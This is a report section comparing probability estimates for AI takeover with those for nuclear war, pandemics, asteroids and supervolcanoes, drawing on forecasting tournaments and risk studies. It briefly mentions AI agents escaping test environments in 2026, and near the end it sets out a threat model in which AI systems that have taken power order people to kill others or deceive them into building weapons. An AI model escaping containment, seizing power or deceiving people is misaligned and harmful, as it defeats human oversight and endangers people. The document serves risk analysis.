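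Tetlock and colleagues concede to sceptics that the tournaments that made superforecasters famous used questions experts had judged between 10% and 90% likely, and that there are statistical reasons to expect the benefits of training and selection to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. They also illustrate, with figures loosely based on tournament results, how much forecasting skill helps someone decide when to sound an alarm. To catch half of the real threats, superforecasters would raise a false alarm in 16% of harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 31%. To catch 99% of the threats, superforecasters would raise a false alarm in 90% of harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 96%. A government that must catch every takeover attempt would therefore gain little from using superforecasters, and would face many false alarms from either group.

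Forecasts may still be useful for ranking risks even when the probabilities themselves are in doubt. If people exaggerate every unlikely disaster tenfold, a danger they put at 3% and one they put at 0.3% are still in the right order. The Covid-19 study is modest evidence that forecasters can rank policies even where nobody can measure each policy's true effect. But the ranking is reliable only if the errors are similar for every risk. If the pool of forecasters is biased towards worrying about AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, AI could rank too high. This bias affects comparisons within AI less, such as those between two routes to takeover or two ways of preventing it.

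Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, without relying on the exact figures. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. For AI, this means writing plans for several scenarios and choosing in advance the observable events that would trigger a rethink. Two of their examples are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. An official who puts the risk of takeover at 0.1% and one who puts it at 10% could agree on both triggers and on what to do if either event occurred.

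## Comparison with nuclear war, pandemics and other risks to humanity

A government deciding how much to spend guarding against AI takeover, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts needs some idea of how likely each one is. Forecasters give percentages for all of these risks, but the evidence for those percentages ranges from geological records covering millions of years to arguments alone.

### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

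Scientists use craters and telescope observations to estimate how often objects of each size hit the Earth. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, estimates that an object about 30 metres across, large enough to destroy a city, hits about once a century. One about three kilometres across, which would devastate the whole world, hits about once in 10 million years. Astronomers can improve on these averages because they have worked out the paths of 95% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of such an asteroid hitting in the coming century is 1 in 120,000.

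Volcanoes are harder to survey. Willis and colleagues estimate that a supereruption happens about once every 15,000 years, which implies a 0.5% chance over 75 years. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a range from once every 60,000 years to once every 6 million years for eruptions as large as Toba's, 74,000 years ago. So even a risk with a geological record can be uncertain by a factor of 100. Volcanologists also doubt that a single eruption could kill everyone.

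Adding up the known natural hazards would miss any that nobody has discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, get round this by using the length of time that humans have survived. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, then

P(surviving t years) = e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the true risk is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 too, since a risk that high would give a 10% chance of surviving that long. Using the two million years of the genus *Homo* instead lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000.

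One objection is that only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can do this calculation, so a long record of survival might be luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models. If science depends on a single chance development, such as language, correcting for this bias changes their limits by less than a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually early, so their records would be short. The bias is severe only if science takes a nearly fixed time of around 200,000 years to develop, which they find implausible. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions another objection, from the risk researcher Seth Baum, that modern civilisation depends on fragile systems that early humans didn't have.

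None of this limits the risk from AI, nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, because early humans faced none of them.

### Nuclear war

In 2022, forecasters in the XPT disagreed about how to use the 77-year record of nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports that most took the past rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero, since the bombs dropped on Japan killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted every hostile use, which gives one or two events in 77 years. Some applied the "rule of three", by which an event that hasn't happened in n years probably has a yearly chance below 3/n, or 3.9% in this case. That yearly chance would add up to about 95% by 2100, so the record rules out very little.

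Forecasters can also learn something from near misses by listing the false alarms and crises of the Cold War and estimating how likely each was to end in war. But they have to decide what counts as a near miss, and governments may have kept some secret. Another method multiplies the probabilities of each step from a crisis to a war. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes one such calculation with four steps, whose author openly chose his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist. According to Willis and colleagues, estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%.

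Researchers also disagree about the death toll. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, mostly through a "nuclear winter" in which soot blocks sunlight and crops fail. Another team expects much less soot and a milder outcome. Better climate models could narrow this disagreement, but not the uncertainty about whether a leader will order an attack.

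Researchers have good models of climate change as a hazard but know little about its worst consequences. Willis and colleagues put the chance of more than 4°C of warming below 1%. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, researchers still debate whether climate change could cause human extinction. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill conclude that the direct risk is very low, while others argue that the worst cases have been studied too little.

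### Pandemics

Natural pandemics have a long historical record. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that European diseases killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Modellers estimate the chance of a worse pandemic by fitting a curve to past outbreaks and extending it. The result depends heavily on which curve they choose, because some curves make enormous death tolls practically impossible while others give them a non-negligible probability.

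Engineered pandemics have only partial precedents, such as laboratory infections, state weapons programmes, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's attempt to make a weapon from anthrax. Beard and colleagues compare two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape, and the results differed by a factor of more than ten million. That range is wider than the one among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report on AI, so people who follow the same steps can reach very different estimates on other subjects too.

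There is even less evidence for estimating the probability of AI takeover. All the estimates of AI risk that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on opinion. The escapes of AI agents from test environments in 2026 might serve as near misses, as the Cold War's false alarms do for nuclear war. However, there is no agreed account of how an escape would lead to takeover, whereas historians can describe how a false alarm might have led to a launch.

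### One group's estimates of every risk

In the XPT, the same people considered several risks, so their estimates can be compared. The table gives the superforecasters' medians, as Hadshar reports them, beside Ord's estimates from his 2020 book *The Precipice*. In the XPT, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction includes a fall in population to below 5,000. Ord's existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction.

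| Cause | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 16.7% |

The pathogen figures are weaker than the others because they come from a single survey after the tournament, which most participants answered. FRI left the pathogen questions out of the tournament itself because its funders were worried about spreading dangerous ideas.

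The superforecasters think a nuclear catastrophe is almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI is five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing the medians suggests they expect fewer than one in 50 nuclear catastrophes to kill everyone, compared with nearly one in five AI catastrophes. The gap between AI and nuclear weapons might be more than fivefold if the question were about losing control of the future, since a nuclear war could kill billions and still leave the survivors in charge.

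Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree about the risk from nuclear weapons. His figure for AI is 26 times theirs, and his figure for engineered pathogens is 330 times theirs. His broader definition could explain much of the difference for AI, because it includes takeovers that leave people alive, but it seems less likely to explain the difference for pathogens. Ord puts the AI risk at 100 times the nuclear risk and the superforecasters put it at five times, which contradicts Hadshar's claim that they agree on the ratios between risks. Ord intends his numbers only to show the right order of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to regard them as partly guesswork.

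The superforecasters' figures for extinction from the five causes in the table add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. FRI asked about the total separately, and the medians for each cause don't have to add up to the median for the total. The forecasters may also have been thinking of causes that aren't in the table, or may have written 1% because it is a round number that sounds small.

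The superforecasters gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 despite these low probabilities. But when FRI asked them after the tournament to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks, they gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as neglected, which is a reason to spend extra money on it even if another danger is greater.

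### Whether experts are gloomier only about AI

Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did for both nuclear weapons and AI. In the table, the AI figures come from about 30 AI experts and the nuclear figures from 13 nuclear experts.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
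| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9.05% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.0 |

The ratio between the two groups' estimates of extinction risk is almost the same for both technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute says the groups were furthest apart on AI. This is true in percentage points, largely because both groups gave AI higher probabilities.

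A general difference in outlook probably explains part of the gap between experts and superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and diseases. Experts in other fields put nuclear catastrophe at 8%, the same as nuclear experts, so special knowledge of nuclear weapons can't fully explain the higher figure. One commenter on FRI's announcement suggested that joining a long tournament about the end of the world was a stranger choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, and that the experts who joined were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. FRI could test this with a personality questionnaire.

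Experts and superforecasters differed by only a factor of two on the probability that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity. Most of their disagreement was about whether anyone would survive afterwards, which FRI thinks may reflect different views of nuclear winter. On AI, they disagreed mostly about whether the catastrophe would happen in the first place. Experts' pessimism is therefore not limited to AI, but doubt about whether the danger is real at all seems to be stronger for AI.

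### AI's share of the total

In its ninth wave, LEAP asked about catastrophes from any cause as well as from AI. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of each respondent's total risk. The median share was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

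The median for an AI catastrophe with slow progress was 2%. If that is 30% of the total risk, the total is about 7%, which leaves about 5% for everything other than AI. The non-AI risk is also about 5% with rapid progress. This arithmetic is rough because it mixes medians, but it suggests that experts expect rapid progress to add danger from AI without much changing the other risks.

However, the experts disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Those who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who attributed a small share saw war and disease as dangers independent of AI.

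Suppose someone expects a 4% chance of catastrophic nuclear war and a 2% chance of a catastrophic AI takeover, and assumes the two never happen together. They also think AI would contribute to a quarter of the wars, perhaps by misreading a radar signal. The total risk is 6% whether or not they attribute those wars to AI. The risk from AI is 2%, a third of the total, if they count only takeovers, and 3%, half of the total, if they include the wars AI helped to start. If an AI specialist and a nuclear specialist both include those wars, adding their figures gives 7%, which is too high because it counts the shared wars twice.

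One test of whether AI caused a catastrophe is whether it would have happened without AI. This works fairly well for a single false alarm, but badly for an engineered disease if AI saved its makers two years of a ten-year project, or for a war in a world where AI had already prevented an earlier one. By 2100, AI may be part of every army and laboratory, as electricity is now, and listing it as a cause of a war might then be as uninformative as listing electricity.

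Catastrophes can also have several causes. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that the asteroid that probably killed off the dinosaurs struck a world already stressed by huge volcanic eruptions. Likewise, a society recovering from nuclear war might be unable to contain an AI system that it could otherwise have shut down.

The label "AI" covers misuse by terrorists but may not cover every AI takeover. If AI systems seized power by releasing a virus, a forecaster might record the result as a pandemic.

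### Yearly rates and safety standards

Engineers and regulators usually state risks per year. If the risk is the same every year, a probability P over 75 years converts to a yearly rate of

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/75)

The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 is equivalent to about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the experts' 3% to about 1 in 2,500. Both are far above the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes together, which is likely below 1 in 870,000. If humans had faced a yearly risk of 1 in 2,500 for the past 200,000 years, they would almost certainly have died out.

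The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core, and the US Bureau of Reclamation has a guideline of the same size for the failure of a dam. The superforecasters' figure for human extinction is half that benchmark, and the experts' figure is four times the benchmark. But damage to a reactor core may kill nobody, as at Three Mile Island, while a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 20,000 amounts to 400,000 deaths a year on average, with eight billion people alive. A risk that regulators would accept for one reactor could therefore be far too high for the whole species.

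Engineers calculate a reactor's risk largely from records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, but the AI figures are medians of opinions. Regulators accept some risk from dams and reactors because both are useful. Willis and colleagues similarly argue that people should weigh AI's dangers against its benefits, whereas an asteroid has none.

A constant yearly rate suits asteroids, because the number crossing the Earth's path hardly changes in a century, but it doesn't suit AI, which is changing quickly. The XPT's forecasts for three dates show this difference. For each period, the table gives the added probability of extinction divided by the number of years.

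| Period | AI, superforecasters | AI, experts | Natural causes other than disease, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 8 million a year | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 2 million |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 1.7 million |

The natural risk is almost constant and fits within Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' likely limit. The superforecasters' estimate of the yearly risk from AI rises more than 500-fold, so an average of 1 in 20,000 is far too high for the 2020s by their own forecasts. The experts' estimate is highest for 2030 to 2050 and then falls a little. This pattern would make sense if the main danger comes when people first build AI systems that could take over, and declines once people have either learned to control them or failed.

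### Which methods deserve most trust

Beard and colleagues informally rated ten ways of estimating risks to humanity for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness to policymakers. No method did well on all four. Large scientific models adapted to extreme cases, such as climate models and models of asteroid orbits, scored high on everything except ease of use. Individual opinion scored very low for its handling of uncertainty, and ordinary surveys of experts did only slightly better.

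They also rated Bayesian networks highly. In these diagrams, the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Unlike a simple chain of multiplied steps, a network can show that one cause, such as careless developers, makes several steps more likely at once. Nobody had used one to study existential risk directly, and for AI someone would still have to supply the probabilities.

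Beard and colleagues recommended replacing simple surveys about AI with structured methods such as Delphi studies. They describe how the researcher David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many at first rejected the idea. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't happen and had them imagine what properties such a disease would need. In the end only one still thought it impossible, and that person gave a reason others could examine, which was that public health measures would stop the disease.

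Willis and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that structured elicitation would probably be inadequate for very new or poorly understood risks, and say they would have low confidence in a probability for such risks from any source. They describe how each risk might unfold, which parts of the process researchers understand, and where someone could intervene, rather than ranking risks by probability. Experience since 2020 partly supports both sides. The XPT and LEAP produced clearer questions and better reasons than earlier surveys, but months of structured discussion in the XPT, which couldn't supply missing evidence, hardly reduced the disagreement about AI.

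RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines scenarios instead of asking for a percentage. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND researchers considered whether AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or malicious geoengineering. They judged that AI was unlikely at the time to wipe out humanity on its own, but that it could do great damage if someone programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist says he finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible dangers than AI doom.

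This approach is useful because it shows the physical obstacles to killing everyone, which a percentage doesn't show, but it is less useful for estimating the risk of takeover. Existential Risk Observatory, the campaign group that helped to launch TakeOverBench, replies in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that AI systems already in control would have no need to hurry. They could order some people to kill others, or have people build weapons under a false pretext, and if the first plan failed they could try again. Obstacles that would prevent an AI system from killing everyone in a surprise attack might not stop one that had already taken power. An estimate based on such scenarios therefore has to include the chance that takeover comes first, and the only figures available for that chance are still people's opinions.
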